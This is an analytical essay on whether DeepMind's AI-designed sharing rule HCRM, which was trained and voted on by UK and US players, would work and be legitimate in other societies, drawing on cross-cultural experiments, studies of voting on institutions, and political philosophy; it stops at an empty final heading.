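A brief search found no test of HCRM, or of a similar AI-designed sharing rule, with players outside the UK and the USA, so any prediction has to rely on evidence about individual parts of the game. Players vote after seeing what everyone contributed and received, so HCRM could do worse elsewhere if people contributed differently under it, or if they contributed the same amounts but judged the results differently.

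### Reactions to losing a share

HCRM pays almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half of their coins. This helps the group only if those players then contribute more. In the 16 cities, low contributors who lost tokens to punishment raised their contributions least where antisocial punishment was most common. If people in Athens reacted to losing their share the way students there reacted to deduction points, HCRM would make low contributors poorer without enlarging the fund. Those players would then have good reason to vote for another rule.

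A lost share is easier to interpret than a deduction point. Students in Athens also punished generous players, so contributing more gave only limited protection. HCRM treats the same contributions the same way every round, and Koster and colleagues describe it as a strong incentive for players to compete to contribute more. People who ignored deduction points because they expected punishment either way would have a reason to respond to HCRM. They would still have to work out the pattern from ten rounds of payouts, and people who distrust whoever runs the rule might still contribute little.

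HCRM also cannot penalise a group whose members all hold back equally. If four players each start with 10 coins and contribute 3, they each end the round with 11.8 coins, the same as under equal division. A player who then contributes more than the others should receive a larger share, which could cause contributions to rise. Whether anyone tries this may depend on local habits.

The network was also trained on little unusual behaviour. Koster and colleagues note that the virtual players sometimes faced payouts unlike any in the human data, so their reactions were extrapolations. In a population with very different habits, more of the game would involve situations where little human evidence supported either the virtual players' behaviour or the rule.

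### What people in different countries consider fair

Suppose instead that contributions and payouts were the same everywhere. Votes could still differ, because people disagree about which inequalities are fair.

Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden compared Americans and Norwegians in *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*. They hired 1,334 people online to do short tasks and matched their work in pairs. In each pair, one worker initially received $6 and the other nothing. In each country, 1,000 adults, broadly representative in age, gender and region, each decided whether to redistribute the money in one real pair. These "spectators" gained nothing from their decision and didn't know the workers' nationality.

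The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three versions. In one, a lottery had decided who got the $6. In another, the more productive worker got it. The third also used a lottery, but redistribution took $2 from the winner for every $1 the other worker received.

The researchers measured the inequality each spectator chose by dividing the difference between the two workers' final incomes by their sum. The result is 0 if both workers receive the same amount and 1 if one receives everything. Across the three versions, Americans averaged 0.43 and Norwegians 0.24. Basing the earnings on merit instead of luck raised the figure by 0.20 in the USA and 0.15 in Norway. The cost of redistribution had no clear effect in either country.

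The researchers used the first two versions to estimate how common three views of fairness are.

| View of fairness | Americans | Norwegians |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian: inequality is unfair whether it comes from luck or merit | 15.3% | 35.6% |
| Meritocratic: inequality is fair if it comes from merit but not from luck | 37.5% | 42.5% |
| Libertarian: inequality is fair in both cases | 29.4% | 13.8% |

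These views correspond loosely to the sharing rules. In the DeepMind game, chance determines each player's endowment, but players choose what fraction to contribute. Someone who rejects inequality due to luck but accepts inequality due to choice should like the liberal egalitarian rule, and HCRM follows a similar principle. An egalitarian should prefer equal division, and a libertarian should accept payouts based on the number of coins each player contributed. The correspondence is loose because "merit" in the experiment meant productivity, not the choice to contribute.

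HCRM won 66.2% of the votes against equal division. For a rough estimate of how it would do elsewhere, suppose another population had 20 percentage points more egalitarians, about the difference between Norway and the USA. If these extra egalitarians came in proportion from both sides and all voted for equal division regardless of their earnings, HCRM would still win, but with only about 53% of the votes.

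Norway and the USA are both rich Western countries. *Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar experiment with 65,800 people in 60 countries, which the polling company Gallup ran as part of its 2018 World Poll. Spectators could leave the $6 where it was, move a quarter of it or split it equally. In the costly version, half of any money they moved disappeared.

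On average, merit raised the inequality that spectators accepted by 0.26, and the cost of redistribution raised it by 0.05. For a later version of the study, Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* reports averages of 0.37 for luck, 0.42 for luck with a cost and 0.68 for merit. The later figures imply a somewhat larger effect of merit, which is at least five times the effect of cost in both versions.

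Countries differed mainly in how much inequality due to luck people accepted, with Norwegians accepting the least and Chinese respondents the most, according to a 2025 working paper by Almås and colleagues. AlphaGalileo's *Luck or merit?*, a press release on the study's journal publication in September 2026, reports that most people in China and India opposed redistributing gains that came from chance. In *Attitudes to inequality* (2022), a review by Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, the share of meritocrats in a country has a correlation of 0.62 with the logarithm of national income per person.

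A follow-up study found a similar contrast with a different task. More than 6,000 adults in Shanghai and Norway decided whether to equalise payments between two children who had done the same work, and Norwegians were far more inclined to do so (Urban, 2025, *Fair or Unfair?*). However, Bertil Tungodden, one of the researchers, points out in Science Norway's *Which inequalities do people think are okay?* that people in different countries may understand "luck" differently, and that in some cultures everything that happens has a meaning.

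From this evidence, the libertarian rule looks like HCRM's strongest rival in China and India, because it lets players keep the advantage of a lucky endowment. But voters in the game have money at stake. In unequal groups in the UK and the USA, about three-quarters of tail players (those with small endowments) chose HCRM over the libertarian rule, compared with 22% of head players (those with large ones). If head players voted the same way elsewhere, tail players' support would have to fall to about 59% before HCRM lost, so many tail players would have to vote for a rule that usually pays them less.

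### Fairness and punishment give different predictions

Eleven countries appear in both the fairness study and the 16-city experiment. The table lists them from highest to lowest by how much students in their cities contributed when they could punish one another. The ranks are out of all 60 countries and come from charts in the 2020 presentation. They are only approximate, since many countries with adjacent ranks had similar results.

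| Country | Inequality accepted when due to luck (1 = least) | Effect of merit on inequality accepted (1 = largest) |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 28 | 11 |
| Switzerland | 8 | 12 |
| UK | 14 | 14 |
| South Korea | 19 | 19 |
| Germany | 37 | 33 |
| Australia | 6 | 2 |
| China | 60 | 59 |
| Russia | 32 | 15 |
| Ukraine | 41 | 36 |
| Turkey | 13 | 9 |
| Greece | 24 | 8 |

The order of contributions is only weakly related to the ranking for luck (a rank correlation of about 0.2) and almost unrelated to the ranking for merit. Turkey is next to the UK in accepting inequality due to luck, and Greece is close to the USA. Yet students in Istanbul and Athens punished contributors heavily, while those in Nottingham and Boston rarely did. Students in Chengdu also punished contributors relatively little, but China is at the opposite end from Norway in accepting inequality due to luck.

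So the two kinds of evidence point to different places where HCRM might fail. Athens is a harder test than Chengdu if the habits behind antisocial punishment matter most, but Chengdu is harder if views about luck do. A single measure of cultural distance from the UK and the USA would miss this difference. The table covers only 11 countries, and one study sampled students while the other sampled general populations, so it can't show that antisocial punishment and views about luck are unrelated. But it gives no reason to use one as a substitute for the other.

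It is also unclear how far a spectator's view of fairness carries over to a vote. In a follow-up by Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden, 73% of Americans and 68% of Norwegians said their view of a fair income distribution was very or moderately important to how they voted in elections. In *Fairness and Support for Redistribution*, Harrs and Sterba (2025) combined experimental games with surveys in the USA and five European countries, and found that egalitarians, meritocrats and libertarians differed greatly in their support for taxes and transfers. But a survey answer doesn't change what the respondent earns, whereas a vote in the DeepMind game affects the voter's earnings a few minutes later.

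### A small change could reverse the closest result

HCRM's narrowest win was against the liberal egalitarian rule, with 951 of 1,744 votes. It would have lost if 80 of its voters had switched. With endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4, HCRM won 172 of 332 votes (51.8%), and seven switches would have reversed the result.

With endowments of 10, 2, 2 and 2, HCRM lost even in the UK and the USA. It got 43.5% of the votes according to the preprint by Koster and colleagues, and about 46% according to the counts in the published article. When Koster and colleagues combined the two most unequal conditions, HCRM had 47.4% of the votes, which they could not distinguish from a tie (p = 0.19).

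The overall majority therefore depended partly on the mix of groups the researchers recruited. About a fifth of the votes came from groups in which everyone had 10 coins, where HCRM did best. If every group had had the most unequal endowments, the liberal egalitarian rule would probably have won the vote, even in the same country.

The two rules differ mainly in how harshly they treat players who contribute less than half of their coins, so if HCRM lost this contest elsewhere, it would not mean that people rejected its approach. Studies of luck and merit provide little evidence about that difference. Evidence on punishment is more relevant, and Boston and Nottingham were among the three pools with the least antisocial punishment.

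### Why HCRM might win anyway

HCRM's central sharing removes peer punishment, in which players pay to take money from one another. That was the most direct way to act on hostility towards generous people. A resentful player can still contribute less, but this shrinks the fund for everyone and the player may lose their own share. They can also vote against the rule, but only once, after all the rounds under it are over.

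If Sylwester and colleagues are right that competition for status explains much antisocial punishment, the same competition could raise contributions under HCRM. In the peer punishment game, players can get ahead of someone by paying to punish them. Under HCRM, a player can earn a larger share by contributing more, which leaves smaller shares for the others because the four shares must add up to one.

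The 16-city results also give some reason to expect similar contributions across societies when there is no punishment. Without it, students in Muscat contributed about as much as those in Boston, and those in Athens almost as much as those in Nottingham. However, these students played with equal endowments and equal division, so they might have reacted differently to a rule that withholds shares.

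The argument for transfer is strongest when everyone starts with the same amount. Tacchetti and colleagues explain that proportional payment then turns the game into several one-player games, so beliefs about other people's honesty or hostility should matter little. HCRM isn't exactly proportional, but it gives generous players at least as strong an incentive.

Koster and colleagues' results from equal groups fit this argument. A rule trained on simulated rational players did about as well as HCRM, which received 71 of 148 votes. If a designer doesn't need human data on how people contribute, differences between populations may not matter much. But 148 votes are too few to rule out a moderate advantage for either rule, and all the voters came from the UK and the USA. With unequal endowments, the rule based on rational players did worse because real head players stopped contributing, and one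 would expect societies to differ most in how people react to inequality.

The best predictor of players' votes, by far, was whether they expected to do better personally. If people elsewhere also vote mainly for the rule that pays them more, HCRM should appeal to the tail-player majority in most societies in a vote against the libertarian rule.

How much people will sacrifice for fairness may vary, though. In their 2022 review, Almås and colleagues describe research in 15 small-scale societies. People in all of them departed substantially from purely selfish behaviour, but how far they departed varied with how much they traded in markets and how much they gained from cooperating. Almås and colleagues also say that no single study has compared the trade-off between fairness and self-interest across countries. Predicting votes on a sharing rule from views about fairness would require that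 comparison.

### The same payouts, opposite majorities

Even if everyone voted out of self-interest, two populations could choose different rules. The voting formula fitted to the UK and US players measures payouts relative to endowments, but other people might care about how many coins they receive, regardless of their endowment.

The following example uses invented payouts. A group has endowments of 10, 4, 4 and 4. Over ten rounds, rule A pays each tail player 1 coin more than rule B does and pays the head player 5 coins less. The first population votes by the original formula. For the second, let $P_A$ and $P_B$ be a player's total payouts in coins under the two rules, and divide the difference by 5.5, the group's average endowment, for everyone:

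$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left[-1.4\,(P_A - P_B)/5.5\right]}$$

| Voter | Change in payout under A | Probability of voting for A, first population | Probability of voting for A, second population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each tail player | +1 coin | 58.7% | 56.3% |
| Head player | −5 coins | 33.2% | 21.9% |
| Expected share of all votes | | 52.3% | 47.7% |

Rule A wins in the first population and loses in the second, although the payouts are identical. In both, players lean towards the rule that pays them more, and only the strength of that preference differs. The head player's loss of 5 coins counts as half an endowment in the first population but almost a full average endowment in the second.

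This reversal depends on rule A paying out 2 coins less in total, which could happen if the head player contributed less under that rule. Both populations would favour A if the three tail players gained equal amounts and together gained at least as much as the head player lost. Differences in how people weigh payouts therefore matter most when a rule helps the majority but makes the group poorer.

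The second population is plausible, since the absolute number of coins was the clearer predictor of votes in two of the contests in the UK and the USA.

### An experiment that would settle the matter

To find out whether HCRM transfers, researchers could repeat the DeepMind game in several countries and retrain the rule in each, with the UK as the baseline. They could add Greece or Turkey, where students punished contributors heavily but adults judge luck and merit much as British adults do, and China, which has a contrasting combination of norms. In each country, separate groups would also play the peer punishment game and make the spectator decisions, so that researchers wouldn't have to rely on norms measured many years ago.

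Each population should vote on the rules trained in every country, as well as on the three traditional rules. If Greek players chose only between HCRM and equal division, HCRM might win easily even though a rule trained on Greek players would have won by more. Players would again know the rules only as two anonymous referees, so their opinions about Britain or AI would not affect the vote.

A rule trained in the UK could compete against one trained in Greece, with the contest run in both countries. If each rule won at home, the best rule would depend on the population. If the British rule won in both countries, it would have transferred, at least to Greece. If the Greek rule won in both, the most likely explanation would be that it was trained better, so the researchers should train several rules in each country to see how much they vary by chance. Such a study seems affordable, since the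 seven training cycles of HCMD-zero cost about $40,000.

A second part of the experiment would separate how people contribute from how they vote. New participants in each country would watch identical recordings of games, each taking the place of one player and receiving that player's payouts, and then vote for one of the two rules. If British and Greek participants voted differently after receiving the same payouts, they must have judged the results differently. If they voted alike after watching the recordings but differently in the live game, the difference in the live game would come from how people contributed.

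The sample would have to be much larger than in the 16-city experiment. Researchers would need about 1,600 voters per country for every pair of rules to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points between two countries. That assumes independent votes, but members of a group share the same experience, so the real number would be higher. Under the same assumption, about 100 voters per country would be enough to detect a difference of 20 points. A small study could therefore detect a large difference between countries in support for a rule, but it could not settle the close contest between HCRM and the liberal egalitarian rule.

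Researchers would also need to recruit the same kinds of people in each country and include adults who are neither students nor regular online workers. Otherwise, a difference between British crowdworkers and Greek undergraduates could come from age, income or experience with such games. They should report votes separately for head and tail players and for each set of endowments, because a national majority could hide opposite preferences among rich and poor players.

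## Do institutions work as well when outsiders choose them?

In the DeepMind experiments, players spent ten rounds under HCRM before they could vote on it, so their contributions in those rounds show how people behave under a rule that somebody else picked. The same people might have contributed more if they had adopted the rule themselves. Whether they would have is a question of fact, separate from whether anyone has the right to impose a rule.

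Field studies suggest that institutions work better when the people who live under them choose them. Indian farmers break irrigation rules less often when they wrote the rules themselves, and Swiss cantons with more democratic participation have less tax evasion. But villages that manage to write their own rules may be more cooperative to begin with. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, cite both findings and explain that even laboratory studies had this problem, because groups that vote for a rule contain more people who like it.

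### The same fine, chosen or imposed

To avoid this problem, Dal Bó and colleagues had a computer overrule some of the votes at random. They put 276 students at Brown University in the USA into groups of four. In each round, every student played a Prisoner's Dilemma with one other member of the group. After ten rounds, the students voted on whether to fine anyone who defected against a cooperator. The table gives a player's points per round.

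| Player's choice | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 50 | 10 |
| Defect, no fine | 60 | 40 |
| Defect, with the fine | 48 | 40 |

Without the fine, defecting always pays more. With it, cooperating pays more only if the partner is very likely to cooperate too. If $p$ is the probability that the partner cooperates, the player should cooperate when

$$50p + 10(1-p) > 48p + 40(1-p),$$

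which requires $p$ to be above 30/32, or about 94%. The fine therefore works only among people who are almost certain of one another.

After the vote, the computer either counted the votes or ignored them and decided at random whether to introduce the fine. The students learned which had happened, but not how many had voted each way. The researchers could then compare students who had voted the same way and faced the same fine, and differed only in whether the fine came from the vote or from the computer's random choice.

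| Cooperation in the first round with the fine | The group chose the fine | The computer imposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Students who had voted for it | 82% | 58% |
| Students who had voted against it | 41% | 42% |
| All students | 72% | 50% |

Choosing the fine made supporters much more cooperative but at first had no effect on opponents. In groups whose votes counted, cooperation was 55 percentage points higher with the fine than without it. Dal Bó and colleagues attribute about 4 of those points to who was in the groups that chose the fine, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the fact that it was chosen by vote. Setting aside the make-up of the groups, an imposed fine thus raised cooperation by roughly 70% as much as a chosen one.

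One explanation for the 14 points is that supporters learn from a successful vote that others in their group agree with them. The researchers tested this with 148 more students, some of whom learned that at least two members of their group had voted for a fine that the computer then imposed. Cooperation among supporters in these groups was 62.5%, still well below 82%, so the information accounts for only about a fifth of the gap.

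The result is less certain when whole groups are compared. Where votes had tied, cooperation over the last ten rounds averaged 52% under a chosen fine and 44% under an imposed one, but there were only 11 such groups and the difference was not statistically significant in the main test. *The Democracy Effect* reanalyzes the 2010 data using another method of removing selection and confirms the effect. It also reports a new experiment in which people did a task and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Voting on the policy made no difference in that experiment. Perhaps a vote helps mainly when people have to rely on one another, although the two experiments differed in other ways too.

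Nearly half of the students voted against the fine, and those with lower math scores were more likely to do so. In a later review of such experiments, Dal Bó reports new evidence that votes for efficient rules may depend on how well people understand the game. A group that chooses for itself can therefore lose by rejecting a rule that would have helped. The "outsider" in the 2010 experiment was a random draw, with no motives to resent, whereas people might resent the motives of a foreign government or company.

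### Groups that voted on whom to punish

A vote can also change the rule itself. Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009), in *Who to punish?*, let groups of four decide by majority whose earnings their members could reduce. The game was close to the one in the 16 cities, with a return of 0.4, and the 160 players were again students at Brown. They voted separately on punishing people who contributed less than the group's average, exactly the average, or more than the average. Half of the groups played first with no punishment and then with unrestricted punishment before they voted, while the other half voted before playing.

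The 2005 working paper, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?*, gives the outcome of all 160 group votes.

| What the group allowed | Number of votes |
|---|---|
| Punishing below-average contributors only | 98 |
| No punishment | 56 |
| Punishing below-average and average contributors | 4 |
| Punishing average contributors only | 2 |
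| Punishing above-average contributors | 0 |

Students cast 111 of 640 votes (17%) in favour of allowing punishment of high contributors, but no group ever had a majority for it. Low contributors were more likely than others to vote this way. Voting also gave groups a chance to learn, since many banned all punishment in their first vote but nearly all allowed punishment of low contributors by their last.

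Groups that voted to allow punishment only of low contributors contributed and earned more than they had under unrestricted punishment. Ertan and colleagues also counted how often a player who contributed less than another group member ended the round with more money. This always happens without punishment. It happened in 72% of cases when anyone could punish anyone, and in 35% under the restricted rule. But the researchers never imposed the restricted rule on a group that had not voted for it, so the gains may come entirely from the rule itself rather than from the vote.

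Whether a vote would end antisocial punishment in Athens or Muscat depends on how many people there would vote to keep it. If 17% of players favour punishing high contributors, the rest oppose it, and people vote independently, a group of four will allow it about 2% of the time. If half favour it, 31% of groups will allow it. In some of the 16 cities, around half of the players punished both free riders and contributors, though someone who punishes contributors in anger may still vote to forbid it.

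Groups also do worse if they have to agree on each punishment as it arises. In *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game*, contributions were highest when individuals could decide on punishments, lower when a majority had to agree, and lowest when the decision had to be unanimous. Groups often failed to agree, so free riders escaped punishment. The vote that helped the groups at Brown only set the rule, and individuals decided when to use it.

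### Moving to the rule one prefers

People can also choose a rule by joining a group that has it. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) fully describes the 2006 experiment that seven European laboratories later repeated. In the first of 30 rounds, 37% of players chose the community with rewards and punishment. By the last round, 93% did, and they contributed an average of 19.4 tokens out of 20. The few players left in the other community contributed nothing.

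At first, members of the community with sanctions spent so much on punishing free riders that they earned less than people in the community without them. If people had voted only once, early on, they would have rejected sanctions.

To find out why it did so well later, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach (2009), in *Voting with Feet*, ran a similar experiment with punishment but no rewards. In eight sessions, players moved freely between the communities. In eight control sessions, the researchers assigned new players to communities by copying the moves from the first eight, so the communities grew at the same pace but no player had chosen their own.

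Members of the punishment community contributed an average of 18.7 tokens when they had chosen it and 11.0 when they had been assigned to it. Outcomes were also far less predictable without choice, because the standard deviation of the communities' average contributions was about 0.9 tokens in the free-choice sessions and 6 in the assigned ones. In the first round, 14 players in the free-choice sessions contributed at least 15 tokens and punished someone who gave less, compared with only one in the assigned sessions.

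Much of this gap comes from sorting, which Dal Bó and colleagues deliberately removed. People who were willing to contribute and punish joined the punishment community first and set its habits before others arrived. A rule may therefore look better among volunteers than it would in a whole population. A country that copies a rule from a successful community doesn't also get that community's founders, and most of the country's residents can't easily leave.

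Two later experiments added voting and discussion to players' ability to move between groups. In *Endogenous sanctioning institutions and migration patterns*, players who could both move and vote on sanctions earned more, had more equal earnings, and moved less than players in a version where the experimenters assigned sanctions to only one group. *Social Norms, Endogenous Sorting and the Culture of Cooperation* reports that players rejected ordinary peer punishment whenever they had a better option, either peer punishment after the group had tried to agree on how much people ought to contribute, or punishment by an elected judge. So when people have a choice, they seem to avoid peer punishment without discussion or a vote, which is the version students faced in the 16 cities.

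### Does everyone value being asked?

All of this might reflect what people in Western countries expect from a fair procedure. Vollan, Landmann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperation and authoritarian values*, tested this idea in China with 150 students in Beijing and 149 workers at a company in Hubei province. Players in groups of three had 10 tokens each, and every token contributed to the fund paid 0.5 tokens to each member. The rule imposed a 2-token fine on anyone who contributed fewer than 10 tokens. A player who kept everything still ended up with 3 tokens more than if they had contributed everything, so any effect of the rule on contributions had to come from something other than self-interest.

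Everyone played once without the rule, once with the rule imposed and once with a vote on it. The working paper, *Cooperation and Authoritarian Values* (2013), reports these average contributions.

| Percentage of tokens contributed | No rule | Vote on the rule | Rule imposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 64 | 63 | 74 |
| Students | 30 | 37 | 45 |
| Everyone | 47 | 50 | 60 |

Vollan and colleagues conclude that their participants cooperated most under an imposed rule, but the middle column includes the 63% of groups that voted the rule down and then played without it. In groups where the fine applied, average contributions were 59% when the group had chosen it and 60% when the experimenters had imposed it, so voting made almost no difference. In a similar earlier experiment in the West, by Tyran and Feld, contributions were 64% under a chosen rule and 38% under an imposed one. The two studies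 therefore differ mainly in how people responded to a rule they had not chosen.

The harm came from failed votes. Supporters of the fine contributed 1.6 tokens less after a vote rejected it than in the game where nobody had proposed a rule. The researchers count this as part of the effect of democracy, which is reasonable when deciding how to govern. It matters less when asking only whether an imposed rule works worse than the same rule adopted by vote.

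Participants who placed more value on obeying authority, as measured by a questionnaire, responded better to the imposed rule. A participant one standard deviation higher on this scale contributed about 1 token more under the imposed rule, relative to the version with a vote. Among the 132 participants who valued obedience less than average, supporters of the fine contributed 1.4 tokens more when the group had chosen it, much like the students at Brown. Among the other 167, supporters contributed no more when the group had chosen the fine, and even opponents contributed about 1.8 tokens more when the experimenters imposed it than when there was no rule.

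The benefit of a vote therefore differs between people in the same country, and it may differ between countries if their attitudes to authority do. The difference between countries is less certain, because the comparison with the West is between two separate studies and the questionnaire shows only a correlation within China. The workers also played alongside their usual colleagues and had volunteered through their managers. Finally, the authority was local. Participants saw a Chinese-speaking scientist and Chinese research students, and did not know that one of the experimenters was a foreigner, so their deference may not extend to a foreign company's algorithm.

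### Laws carried from one country to another

Real institutions also move between societies, and over much longer periods. Vollan and colleagues quote the economist Douglass North, who said in his 1993 Nobel lecture that economies that adopt another economy's formal rules will perform very differently from the original, because their informal norms and enforcement differ. It is difficult to separate the effects of these two causes.

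The best-known attempt to measure the problem is *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (2003), by Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard. They divided 49 countries into those that had developed their own legal systems and those that had imported them. They classed an import as receptive if the country had adapted the foreign law to local conditions or if its people already knew the law's basic principles, for instance because many had emigrated from the country where the law originated. They classed all other imports as unreceptive.

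The outcome measure, called legality, combined ratings of the courts, the rule of law, corruption, and the risks that a government would break contracts or seize property. Countries that were unreceptive to the law they imported scored lower than the others, which is known as the "transplant effect". How a country had received its law predicted legality better than whether the law was English, French, German or Scandinavian in origin. Higher legality also went with higher income.

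The finding fits the idea that borrowed rules fail where nobody is ready for them, but legality largely measures enforcement. A country may score badly because its people find the law alien, or because a poor or predatory state never paid for honest judges. Colonies with many British settlers counted as familiar with British law, but settlers also brought money, schooling and political influence. Countries with the same former colonial ruler are also not independent cases, a weakness that also affects the correlations between antisocial punishment and the rule of law.

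Some rules imposed by outsiders seem to have worked well. In *The Consequences of Radical Reform* (2011), Acemoglu, Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson studied parts of Germany where French armies had abolished guilds and feudal privileges and introduced the French civil code. Those areas later urbanised faster than the rest, mainly after 1850. In *The French Revolution and German Industrialization* (2016), Kopsidis and Bromley dispute that the French reforms caused this difference, arguing that the claim misreads the history of the German reforms.

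Turkey is a mixed case. It adopted a civil code based on Switzerland's in 1926, and the code lasted for the rest of the century. But it took hold in the courts long before it did in the villages, where many couples went on marrying only in religious ceremonies. Parliament had to pass a series of special laws to give their children legal status.

Laboratory games hold enforcement constant. The experimenters in China collected every fine, so weak courts can't have caused the differences between participants who valued obedience and those who did not.

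### Ostrom's case against single remedies

Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how people manage shared forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, objected to the search for one best rule. In *A Diagnostic Approach for Going Beyond Panaceas* (2007), Ostrom argued that state control, private ownership and community management have each succeeded in some places and failed in others. Whether one works depends on a combination of conditions, such as the size of the resource, whether it moves, how many people use it, what norms they share and who makes the rules. Ostrom therefore wanted analysts to examine the conditions in each case before recommending a solution.

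Improving an irrigation system can make the sharing of water less equal. *Coping with Asymmetries in the Commons* (Ostrom and Gardner, 1993) describes canals in Nepal where the farmers at the head take water before it reaches those at the tail. When floods keep damaging a simple dam, the head farmers need the tail farmers' labour to repair it, so the tail farmers can insist on a fair share of the water. A permanent dam saves everyone work but removes that leverage. Ostrom and Gardner found that the water was less equally divided where the dams were permanent.

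Later evidence mostly supports Ostrom on the value of local fit. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010) reviewed 91 studies of communities managing natural resources and found good support for principles Ostrom had proposed, including that rules should suit local conditions and that users should have a say in changing them. These are case studies, so they also leave open the possibility that communities write good rules because they are already cooperative. Ostrom's long list of conditions also makes the argument hard to refute, because some local difference can explain almost any failure. And diagnosing two places' problems may show that both need the same rule.

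### What carries over to a sharing rule

None of these experiments tested a rule for dividing the fund. The best guess is that a sharing rule imposed from outside would keep much of its effect, as the imposed fine did at Brown, but that letting people vote on the rule could increase the effect in some populations.

A vote should add the least when everyone starts with the same amount, because players under proportional payment then have little need for the confidence a vote might give them. With unequal endowments a vote could matter more, but it may fail to win over the head player, who would often be outvoted. Most head players in unequal groups preferred the libertarian rule to HCRM. At Brown, the students who had voted against the fine were no more cooperative in the next round when their group had chosen it.

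The multi-country experiment proposed earlier could test this directly if a computer ignored the votes of randomly chosen groups. Researchers would then know how much of HCRM's performance depends on people having chosen it, and whether that differs between countries.

Legal history becomes relevant later, when a rule is used outside the laboratory. In the game, the software records every player's endowment and contribution and pays out the correct share at once. A government using HCRM would have to find out what everyone has, because the shares depend on it. Where people can hide their income, a rich person who reports only a tenth of it could contribute that tenth and collect the share of someone who gave everything.

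## When is it legitimate to give one society a rule fitted to another?

Suppose that HCRM raised contributions in Athens as much as it did among British and American players. A resident of Athens could still ask what right anyone had to divide a fund there by a rule that no Athenian had voted for or helped to train. Step by step, the objection is:

1. HCRM's claim to authority is that the people it governs prefer it.
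2. The preferences behind it came from players in the UK and the USA.
3. Other populations differ from those players in ways that affect which rule they prefer.
4. The rule has no other ground for authority.
5. So its claim to authority lapses in other societies.

### Which premises hold?

Nobody disputes where the preferences came from, but the evidence that other populations would prefer a different sharing rule is incomplete. Students in Athens and Muscat punished contributors far more than students in Boston did, and adults in China accept more inequality due to luck than adults in Britain do. But nobody has asked other populations which sharing rule they would prefer, so we don't know whether HCRM would be popular abroad.

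Whether preferences give a rule authority is a moral question, and the answer depends on what "prefer" means. It could mean that the rule suits people, so they would choose it if asked, or that they were asked and chose it. An American election wouldn't choose Canada's prime minister even if Canadians had exactly the same political opinions as Americans.

If a rule only has to suit the people it governs, the case against a single mechanism depends on how populations differ, and the multi-country experiment proposed earlier could settle it. Those differences hardly matter if people must actually choose the rule. In that case, HCRM would lack authority in Athens without a vote, even if every Athenian would have voted for it.

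Koster and colleagues describe their method as using "the same democratic tools for achieving consensus" that societies use to elect representatives and decide policy, but they don't claim that HCRM has authority over anyone outside their experiment. Anyone who wanted to apply HCRM abroad would probably cite the votes it won, because they are its main advantage over the rules philosophers had already proposed.

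That leaves the claim that the rule has no other ground for authority. It is false if good results are enough.

### Can good results justify a rule?

On outcome-based views, a rule's results justify it, no matter who supplied the training data. Utilitarians, for example, compare rules by the total happiness they produce. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a subtler test, in which an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. If Athenians want a well-funded common pool but can't sustain one by punishing one another, a foreign rule that sustains it for them might pass Raz's test.

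Koster and colleagues report that HCRM struck a better balance than rival mechanisms between how much groups earned in total and how equally they shared it. But they measured this among British and American players, so anyone who defends using the rule in another society because of its outcomes needs new evidence from that society.

An appeal to results also needs an agreed standard for judging them. Suppose four players start with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins. Under one rule they end an average round with 10, 7, 7 and 7, and under another with 16, 6, 6 and 6. Someone who wants the largest total prefers the second rule, which produces 34 coins instead of 31, while someone who cares most about the poorest players prefers the first, which leaves them with 7 each instead of 6. Norwegians and Americans differ on how much inequality is acceptable, so an exporter who appeals to results has to choose a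 standard that people disagree about.

A rule may not be legitimate even if it produces excellent results. An accountant who would manage your money better than you do has no right to take it over. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) similarly distinguishes principles that are justified from principles that people have actively endorsed. In his account, endorsement can make principles binding in a way that a good justification alone does not.

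Outcome-based views are most persuasive when the benefit is large, nearly everyone would recognise it as a benefit, and there is no time to ask. A doctor may operate on an unconscious patient for these reasons. Dividing a common fund is rarely an emergency, and asking people takes little effort.

### Giving the governed a say

John Locke argued that a government's authority comes from the consent of the people it governs. Taken literally, this requires every person's agreement, which no large society obtains. Under procedural views, authority requires only a fair process in which everyone affected has a say, and the result can bind even those who opposed it.

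Gabriel, who works at DeepMind, applies this approach to AI. Gabriel argues that even if somebody discovered the true moral theory, they could not convince everyone of it by evidence and reasoning, so building AI around it would impose one group's values on others. Gabriel therefore proposes looking for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, and considers three ways of finding them.

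One approach is to look for an "overlapping consensus", principles that people already support for different religious or philosophical reasons. Gabriel's main example is human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions. Human rights would rarely be enough to choose between sharing rules, since equal division and proportional payment could both be compatible with them. They might rule out HCRM in some uses, because its tiny payouts to low contributors could violate a right to subsistence if the fund paid for food or medicine. But Gabriel notes that rights to goods and services have much less support in practice than rights against harm.

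Another way is to ask what people would choose from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. A player who might be either the head player or a tail player has no reason to favour one of them. Gabriel tentatively suggests that people behind the veil might oppose large gaps between those who gain from AI and those who lose. This approach could justify exporting a rule without a vote, because people who don't know which society they belong to would presumably choose the same rule for Muscat as for London. But a hypothetical choice doesn't mean that people actually endorse the rule, and they disagree about what they would choose.

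The remaining way is to combine people's actual views, either by adding up their preferences or through voting and discussion. Gabriel sees advantages in voting because it gives each person equal weight and because a majority vote tends to leave more people living under rules they have endorsed. Gabriel thinks this matters most for AI that makes decisions on a national or international scale.

People also need to know what they are voting on. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that transparency makes policies more legitimate but is hard to achieve when the rules come from large neural networks. HCRM is simple enough to show as a map, but the players who voted on it never saw one, so they judged it mostly by their experience of playing under it.

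### Rawls and Walzer on other societies

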